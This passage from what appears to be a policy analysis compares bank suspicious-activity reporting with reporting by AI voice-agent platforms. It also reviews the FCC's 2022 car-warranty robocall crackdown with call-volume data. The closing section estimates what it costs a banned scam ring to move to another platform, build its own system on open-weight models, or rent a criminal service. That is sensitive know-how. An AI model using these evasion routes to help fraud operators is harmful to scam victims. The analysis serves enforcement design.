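A US bank that sees signs of crime must send a *suspicious-activity report* to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, usually within 30 days, and may not tell the customer. The law protects the bank from being sued over the report, and gives banks similar protection when they share suspicions of money laundering with each other under a voluntary scheme. Agent platforms have no equivalent, and they would need a much shorter deadline, because an operator placing 400 calls an hour could make 288,000 calls in 30 days.

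No reliable figure seems to exist for how many suspicious-activity reports investigators use. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are, so FinCEN can't tell banks which ones helped. Sources told BuzzFeed News that nobody reads most of the reports.

Better figures exist for cash reports, which banks file on large cash transactions whether or not they suspect anything. According to the GAO, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search portal to access about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 through 2023. The share could well be higher for reports based on suspicion. An unread report can also become useful years later, when an investigator searches for a name. The GAO found that agencies searched FinCEN's database for about 133,000 cases in 2018, 31% more than in 2014.

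A searchable archive suits money laundering investigations, which can take years, but it would do little to stop a phone scam the same evening. Sending the police 11.4 million bans every six months would also make it hard to find the few worth investigating. Platforms would do better to report cases with an identifiable suspect or a known victim.

Experts also told BuzzFeed News about a loophole that lets a bank report a suspicious transaction, process it anyway and earn fees from it, with little risk of prosecution. An agent platform with the same protection could report Harrow Vale and keep billing it for calls. The protection should therefore apply only if the platform also stops the abuse.

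### Whether to punish companies that report themselves

Reporting abuse can also expose a company's own failures. Telnyx made this complaint after the FCC proposed to fine it over calls it had reported voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties or legal liability.

Suppose a company faces a $4.5 million fine for letting in an illegal caller, and there is a 10% chance that the regulator will find out on its own. Staying silent then costs the company $450,000 on average. If it cares only about the fine, it will report itself only if doing so reduces the fine by more than 90%.

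But a company that could escape every fine by reporting would have little reason to pay for screening. It could approve everyone, report the customers who caused trouble and keep the revenue from the rest. The telephone industry's record supports this worry. Fewer than half of the 9,242 phone companies that had filed with the FCC by late September 2025 had fully installed software to fight robocalls, according to CBS News' *Americans are getting 2.5 billion robocalls a month*. The FCC shut down 1,400 violators that year, according to *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025). Old equipment may have slowed some companies, but if so many fall short despite the risk of losing their business, more would probably do so without that risk.

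A regulator could base the discount on what the company did before and after the abuse. A company that had checked the customer properly, stopped the calls quickly and reported them would pay little or nothing, while one that ignored warnings would pay in full. Telnyx's speed would then support a discount, but its checks on MarioCop would weaken its case.

### What happened after the car-warranty order

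The FCC's action against car-warranty robocalls in July 2022 is the best available test of whether cutting off abusers reduces abuse or just moves it elsewhere. Roy Cox and Aaron Michael Jones, who ran the robocall operation, had already been banned from telemarketing, Cox in 2013 and Jones in 2017, according to the call-blocking company Robokiller. The bans hadn't stopped them, because telephone companies still carried their calls.

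On 7 July the FCC (2022) sent letters to eight telephone companies that tracebacks had connected to the calls, giving them 48 hours to report back. On 21 July the FCC (2022) ordered all US providers to stop carrying the traffic. According to TransNexus' *What happens when providers don't stop robocalls*, a provider could instead investigate and send the FCC a written report.

Warranty calls fell sharply, but it is less clear how much of the fall the FCC caused. Rosenworcel (2023), in *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel*, put the drop at 99%. That matches Robokiller's estimates of nearly one billion calls in June 2022 and fewer than seven million three months later. But YouMail's estimates, quoted in The National Interest's *Is the Government Winning Its War Against Robocalls?*, show that most of the fall came before the crackdown. Calls went from nearly 30 million a day before November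 2021 to about five million a day in June 2022, then to under one million a day after the crackdown. The FCC's *2021 Top Five Robocall Complaints* also reports that complaints about these calls declined in late 2021.

YouMail credits the earlier fall to months of coordinated work by the industry, so its figures still suggest that cutting off callers works. They also suggest that pressure on a few companies was enough, because YouMail found that the campaign had stopped reaching people by 18 July, three days before the order to all providers. More than a year later, the FCC (2023) fined the operation $299,997,000, too late to have caused the fall.

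Other unwanted calls soon filled the gap, as YouMail's estimates show.

| Month | All robocalls per day | Scam and telemarketing calls in the month |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 144.3 million | 2.3 billion |
| July 2022 | 123.1 million | 1.9 billion |
| August 2022 | 144.4 million | 2.3 billion |
| September 2022 | 139.9 million | 2.1 billion |
| July 2026 | 139.3 million | 2.1 billion |

July's dip in robocalls is weak evidence of success for the FCC, because YouMail's *U.S. Phones Received Just Over 3.8 Billion Robocalls in July* (2022) attributes it mainly to Independence Day and two extra weekend days. YouMail's *U.S. Phones Received Just Under 4.5 Billion Robocalls in August* (2022) names a tax-debt campaign as that month's most unwanted, with tens of millions of calls a week. At the call-protection company Hiya, reports of warranty scams fell over a year from more than 25,000 a day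 to fewer than 2,000 a day, and scams about healthcare, Amazon and credit cards overtook them.

How many of the lost calls other callers replaced depends on whether YouMail's or Robokiller's June figure is right. If YouMail's is right, the July crackdown removed only about four million of 144 million daily robocalls, too few to show up in the total. If Robokiller's is right, about 33 million calls a day disappeared, and other callers replaced nearly all of them by August.

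At YouMail's earlier rate of nearly 30 million a day, warranty calls would have made up about a fifth of all robocalls in 2021. They had almost stopped by September 2022, yet YouMail (2022) expected that year's robocall total to be only slightly below 2021's. Other robocalls must have increased enough to offset most of the drop, though some of them were lawful reminders, and some of the increase might have happened even if the warranty calls had continued.

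There is no sign that Cox and Jones switched to other scams. The tax-debt campaign was already running in July, and nobody appears to have linked it to them. The FCC seems to have put one very large caller out of business while others expanded.

Since then, unwanted calls have risen and fallen without lasting improvement. They averaged 2.56 billion a month in the first nine months of 2025, up from 2.14 billion in 2024, according to CBS News. By July 2026 they were back to 2.13 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). Robocalls of all kinds totalled 48.7 billion over the preceding 12 months, compared with the 52.5 billion that Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports for 2025.

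### Where a banned AI operator can go

The cheapest option for a suspended ring is to move to another platform, where it can reuse the student and the company for free if nobody has warned that platform. Otherwise it needs a new student, for $200. WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026) reports that phone-scam victims lost an average of $3,973 in the first half of 2026, so one victim's loss would pay for 19 students.

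The ring could stop using agent platforms by running its own system with open-weight models. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building one would cost $16,120. The ring would then pay for servers instead of a voice supplier. It could also use a ready-made criminal service such as ATHR, which would cost $4,000 plus a tenth of the profits. Either way, the telephone company carrying the calls could still cut the ring off.

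The ring could also go back to human callers, probably through scam compounds that use trafficked labour, since US wages would make the calls unprofitable. Suspending operators could therefore increase demand for forced labour, though relying on human callers would make the fraud harder to expand.

The ring can move to another platform so cheaply that a ban deters it only if its accounts are closed before they earn back the student's $200. That is much more likely if each account has only one line.
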